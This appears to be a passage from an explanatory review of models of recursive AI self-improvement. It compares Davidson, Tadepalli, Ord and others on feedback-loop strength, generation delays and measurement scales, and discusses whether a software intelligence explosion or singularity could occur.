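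Two technologies that would each slow down alone can accelerate together only if each speeds up the other. If better chips speed up software research but better software does nothing for chips, the eigenvalue falls back to 0.8. The pair accelerates when the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which the technologies fall short of 1. Here both fall short by 0.2, which gives a product of 0.04. The cross-effects multiply to 0.09, so the pair accelerates.

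Davidson and colleagues also ran what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

The result depends heavily on those conditions. Full automation of software research is an input, so the six years don't start in 2026. In the simplest model with one technology, where growth explodes if r + b is above 1, the 5% only lowers the threshold for r from 1 to 0.95. The network has more routes for feedback, but the result still depends on high returns in software. Tadepalli adds that the figure of 110% annual growth in software researchers is derived from the calibration, while the AI companies' total headcount has grown by about 140% a year.

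Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for how much the economic loop could add to the strength of 0.56 calculated earlier, assuming that computing power builds up in proportion to output. If two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, the combined strength of the loops passes 1 when each doubling of effective compute raises output by about 20%. Output can mean the revenue of an AI company. Industry revenue has roughly tripled each year while effective compute has grown about tenfold, so each doubling of effective compute has come with about 39% more revenue.

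By this rough calculation, the economic loop could easily matter more than the software loop. But some of that revenue comes from customers starting to use abilities AI already had, and investors have paid for most of the spending. The companies also compete for the same chips, so they can't all buy more at today's prices. The economic loop is also much slower than the software loop, because factories and power stations take years to build.

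### Narrow and broad acceleration

The software loop requires only that AI can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and contrast it with the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI could keep getting better at AI research while improving slowly at most other work.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they still benefit from each gain in efficiency. Suppose the software loop has p = 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency, A, rises as A^0.2. If the benefit to broad capabilities halves every time A rises tenfold, it falls as A^(−0.3). The growth rate of broad capabilities then changes as A^(−0.1), so it falls even as the growth rate of efficiency rises.

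This could happen because algorithms are unusually easy to test. An AI can check within minutes whether a small training run got faster, but it may take years to learn whether a business decision or a medical treatment worked. Progress would then probably be fastest in software, mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

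The economic loop would also contribute less to a narrow acceleration, because it depends on customers paying for useful work. But if better algorithms let AI learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one.

### What each model assumes about automation

The verdicts differ mainly because the models start from different amounts of automation.

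| Model | Research that AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and Shetty | Only improvements within its reach | A jump with each new AI, unless easy improvements are plentiful |
| Cunningham and colleagues | As much as in 2025 and 2026 | Loop of about 0.56, below the threshold |
| Tadepalli | A growing share, but never all | Explosion in 49% of draws |
| Davidson and colleagues | All of it in software | Singularity within six years |

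Tadepalli's equations show that a loop can be weak now and still explode later. Suppose AI can do more kinds of task than it has the computing power to take on. Research labour is then the sum of human and AI labour, and the loop's current strength is the efficiency return, 1.07, times AI's share of that sum. When AI supplies a quarter of the labour, the strength is 0.27. When it supplies about half, the strength is 0.56, the same as in the calibration for today. The strength passes 1 only when AI supplies more than 93% of the labour, but this can happen even though AI never takes over the last task.

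So we should expect a reading below 1 at this stage whether or not an explosion is coming, which makes it at most weak evidence against the simulation that starts from full automation. In a case with no explosion, where the efficiency return is 0.9, the loop would have a strength of 0.56 when AI supplied 62% of the labour, and it would never get above 0.9.

The apple-picking model is harder to reconcile with the others because, in it, AI labour of a given quality runs out of improvements to find. One could test this by watching a company that uses the same AI for several months. If agents are like extra staff, they should keep finding improvements at a similar rate to people, whereas if they are like short robots, their contribution should fall until a better AI arrives. Anthropic's delay in training its next model might provide a little evidence, though the delay is only six weeks and the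 company can keep improving its existing models.

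## Does the power law itself hold? Delays, functional forms and units

Most of the models so far assume that the pace of progress is a power of the level already reached. Nobody has shown that AI research follows such a law. In August 2026 Ord worked out what changes if it doesn't, and concluded that a singularity is harder to reach than the power law implies.

When dA/dt = kA^p, A eventually outgrows every exponential only if p is above 1, and in that case it also reaches infinity at a finite date. Under other formulas, A can outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date.

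### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Let the pace be any positive function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*; otherwise A never becomes infinite. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1. For A to grow faster than every exponential, its growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to rise without limit.

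Ord's main example meets the second condition but not the first:

dA/dt = A·ln A

The growth rate is ln A, so it rises with A. Starting from A = 2 and counting in years, the first five doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.18 years. Doubling times shrink towards zero, but not by a fixed proportion, and their sum grows without limit. Ten doublings take 2.4 years, a hundred take 4.6 and a thousand take 6.9. A is the exponential of an exponential, so it is finite on every date.

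Ord thinks such a law is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the same formula with a similar argument in 2003. But the range of formulas between an exponential and a singularity is narrow, and a little duplicated work or rising difficulty would push growth outside it. Ord says this possibility would be of minor importance if improvements took effect instantly.

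### Improvements take time

In all of these equations, an improvement speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time needed to go once around this loop the generation time. He proves that A then has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
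- The gains in A add up without bound.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many generations finish by some finite date, and A passes every level by then if the total gains are unbounded. A loop needs both a finite total time and unbounded total gains, and doing extremely well on one can't make up for failing the other.

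The table compares two loops that start at A = 1. In the first, every generation takes six months, and A doubles in the first generation, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on. In the second, the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but every generation adds only 1 to A.

| Time | Fixed six-month cycle, growing gains | Cycle that halves, constant gains |
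|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2 | 3 |
| One minute before 12 months | 2 | 20 |
| 12 months | 8 | Infinite |
| 2 years | 1,024 | – |
| 5 years | 3.6 × 10^16 | – |

Only the second loop has a singularity, but one minute before it, A is still just 20. If the generation time couldn't fall below a minute, the second loop would be much less alarming than the first.

Two examples in Ord's paper take this contrast to an extreme. In the first loop, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the generations, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01 and generation n adds only 1/n to A. If the first generation takes six months in both, A in the first loop reaches a number with more than 600 digits in just over a year, but the loop never has a singularity. The second loop has a singularity after about 50 years, though A is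 still below 400 a year before it. So whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows at any level that people could observe.

Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. In the fixed six-month loop above, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 2, then 1.5, and keeps falling towards zero, but the loop never produces a singularity.

Delays have the same effect in continuous models. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modified Jones's equation so that research depends on the AI systems that existed a fixed time D ago, while difficulty depends on the technology of today. Writing B for A^β, they get

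dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from before that period, so B stays finite throughout it. The same is then true of the next period, and so on for ever. The threshold at r = 1 still matters, because with r above 1 the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r every D. With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Without the delay, the same r gives a singularity after about 17 months in their example, which starts at a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

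Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from a similar delay. He defines R as how much an improvement speeds up later research divided by how much it makes later research harder. If R is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves. But if each takes a time τ to feed back, the extra progress can't grow faster than a rate of ln R/τ, much as delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does.

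### Can the delays shrink?

These limits assume that the delay is fixed, or at least has a minimum. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that training, the most obvious delay, can get shorter. Training a leading model takes about three months. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time.

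Ignoring training, Forethought roughly estimated that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If a sixth doubling is used to halve the training time, the whole cycle then runs twice as fast. If companies could repeat this for ever, each cycle would take half as long as the last, and the total time would be finite. So retraining would slow an explosion without removing the singularity.

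The slowdown is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, the time to infinity rises from 5 months to 16 if the first training run takes 100 days, and to 10 months if it takes 30 days. But these simulations treat training as continuous, with no minimum run length, so they can't show what happens when runs stop getting shorter.

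Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. Others take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Davidson and colleagues note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that lags are shortest for software and longest for chip production. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of gains quickly because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

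The main disagreement is over whether improvements that need no retraining from scratch, such as making a model cheaper to run, could be large enough for a very fast takeoff. Forethought thinks they might be. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly and others after a delay. METR's finding that agents' progress on NanoGPT soon levelled off fits Ord's view, but it concerns one small model and agents that have since been replaced by stronger ones.

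If there is a shortest generation time, Ord expects an explosion to have three phases. Growth speeds up while AI takes over and the generation time falls, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out. The speed of the middle phase depends on the shortest generation time. If each generation doubles A, a three-month minimum means A grows 16-fold a year, while a one-week minimum means it grows about a thousandfold every ten weeks. Neither case has a singularity, but people might just about keep up with the first.

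### Whether growth accelerates depends on the scale

There is no agreed scale for AI ability, and the choice of scale affects every measured exponent. If ability measured as A grows exponentially, then ability measured as log A grows linearly, as the ratings of chess programs did.

The scale can also move a measured elasticity across the threshold of 1. In the growth equation with p = 1.5, a 1% rise in A always raises the pace of A by 1.5%. If we measure the same system by B = ln A, a 1% rise in B raises the pace of B by 0.5B%. This elasticity is 0.35 when A is 2 and passes 1 only when A reaches 7.4. Until then, someone using the logarithmic scale would see diminishing returns in a system heading for a singularity.

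Measuring A on a logarithmic scale doesn't change the date of a singularity, because ln A goes to infinity when A does. Ord shows that the convergence test gives the same answer on any two scales, provided that each grows without bound whenever the other does. That makes it more reliable than a test for faster-than-exponential growth, since growth at the rate A·ln A passes that test on the original scale but fails it on the logarithmic one.

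Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, applied the same convergence test to AI before Ord did. They propose that companies use their own records to track the elasticity, and escalate when it gets too close to the threshold. To handle the problem of units, they fix one standard scale based on benchmark errors, and they say the elasticity doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

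The measured elasticity depends on the scale, even if the only change is where the scale has its zero. Suppose A grows as a plain exponential, so that its elasticity is 1, and someone adds 1 to every score. When A is 1, the new score is 2, and a 1% rise in that score means a 2% rise in A and in the pace. The measured elasticity is now 2, though nothing about the AI has changed. The standard scale that Jafari and colleagues propose is zero on a reference date, so if progress is smooth, the elasticity is close to zero just after that date, no matter how fast progress is accelerating. A company that relied on this reading could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

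### When one measure becomes infinite and another doesn't

Some pairs of scales break Ord's rule. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which can grow without limit. They could instead measure the percentage of tasks a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. If the time between failures becomes infinite on some date, that only means the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

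Ord compares this to an infinity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. It appeared at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates and not from anything that happens there.

METR's time horizon resembles the time between failures. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its horizon determines its success rate on one-hour tasks as follows.

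| Time horizon at 50% success | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 100% |

An infinite horizon is therefore not absurd, and a forecast like AI 2027's isn't wrong just because its accelerating curve reached infinity in December 2028. But an infinite horizon may mean less than it seems to. An AI could complete every task of the kind METR uses, however long, and still be bad at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas. Other AIs could still be far better at harder tasks, or do the same tasks with much less computing power.

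A longer horizon also doesn't by itself speed up the feedback loop, because it measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how quickly the AI works. A singularity in AI research would also require generation times to shrink.

Efficiency has a milder version of this problem. Even infinite efficiency might not make an AI better than people at everything. With unlimited computing power, it might solve every problem whose answer a computer can check but still plateau on work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

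### What a local measurement can show

Whether the integral of 1/f(A) converges depends on f at every level of A, up to infinity. Measurements cover only a short range of A, so Ord concludes that they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless there is already good reason to assume a particular formula for f.

If growth follows dA/dt = A·ln A, an observer who assumes a power law will predict a singularity that never happens. The equation's elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is above 1 for all A > 1. When A is 1,000, the observer measures an elasticity of 1.14 and, from that and the current pace of growth, calculates that the singularity is exactly one year away. A year later, A is about 140 million and the same calculation still gives one year, as it does at every level of A.

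The opposite error is possible too. Suppose dA/dt = √A + A²/1000, starting from A = 1. The elasticity is 0.50 at first and doesn't pass 1 until A is about 63. But the second term eventually becomes much larger than the first, and A becomes infinite after 22 years. A technology could follow such a path if AI were of little use to researchers until it reached a certain level.

A steadily rising growth rate isn't proof of a singularity either. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never reach a singularity.

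For the same reasons, the loop strength of 0.56 calculated for 2025 and 2026 doesn't rule out an explosion, and a later value of 1.2 wouldn't prove one. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also check whether the elasticity is rising and how far generation times could fall. This fits the recommendation in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, that researchers track gains and the time between generations together, because a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

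Measuring a single company can also give a different answer from measuring the whole industry. Burtsev shows that improvements that spread between companies can make an industry's progress self-amplifying even if no single company's loop is above the threshold. He also points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A loop just past the threshold may at first be too slow to notice, while heavy spending can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak.

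Even if the power law is correct, an observer needs a lot of data to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at one known rate. In their example, if each improvement doubles A, the observer needs about eight or nine improvements to keep the chance of error at 5%. By then, about 90% of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If each improvement raises A by only 1%, their formula gives about 130 improvements, which together increase A less than fourfold, and about 60% of the time is still left. Smoother progress would thus give more warning, but real observers see only occasional model releases.

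Uncertainty about the exponent r also makes the average predicted date useless. Li and colleagues took a published range for r and kept only the values above 1, where the power law guarantees a singularity. The median time to the singularity was 17 months, and 15% of the times were longer than five years, but the average was infinite because an r barely above 1 puts the singularity extremely far in the future.

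### In defence of the power law

Ord's results are correct, but they concern what happens as A goes to infinity. Forecasters mostly want to know about the next hundredfold or thousandfold improvement, and a power law can be accurate over that range even if it is wrong in the long run.

The false alarm above shows how accurate a power law can be even when it is the wrong law. Suppose the true law is A·ln A, and an observer fits a power law to it at A = 1,000. The power law predicts a singularity that never comes. Yet A rises about 300-fold, over seven months, before the prediction is too high by a factor of two, which is better than most technology forecasts do.

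Ruling out a singularity may not change the dates in a forecast much either. On AI 2027's accelerating curve, the time horizon reached ten years of work after 16 doublings, each taking 10% less time than the last. If no doubling could take less than a month, there would be no singularity, and the curve would reach ten years about two days later. For the longest horizon considered, 1,200 years, the delay would be under three months.

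The power law is much harder to justify far outside the measured range. An estimate of r from the past decade is weak evidence about the fortieth doubling, when the most important delay may be one that nobody notices today. A three-month training run hardly limits progress when new models come out every year or two, but it would be the main limit if everything else took a week. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. This is sensible because these times are much easier to measure than r and would show how close the loop is to its limits.

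Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, which works like a minimum generation time. If every improvement had to wait that long, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. But a loop that doubled A every 14 days would still multiply A by about 70 million in a year, so progress can be far too fast to manage even when a singularity is impossible.

Ord stresses that AI research could become dangerously fast without sustained acceleration. If automation made it ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. Training efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year. Ten years of such gains in one year would improve it about 59,000-fold, with a growth exponent of exactly 1.
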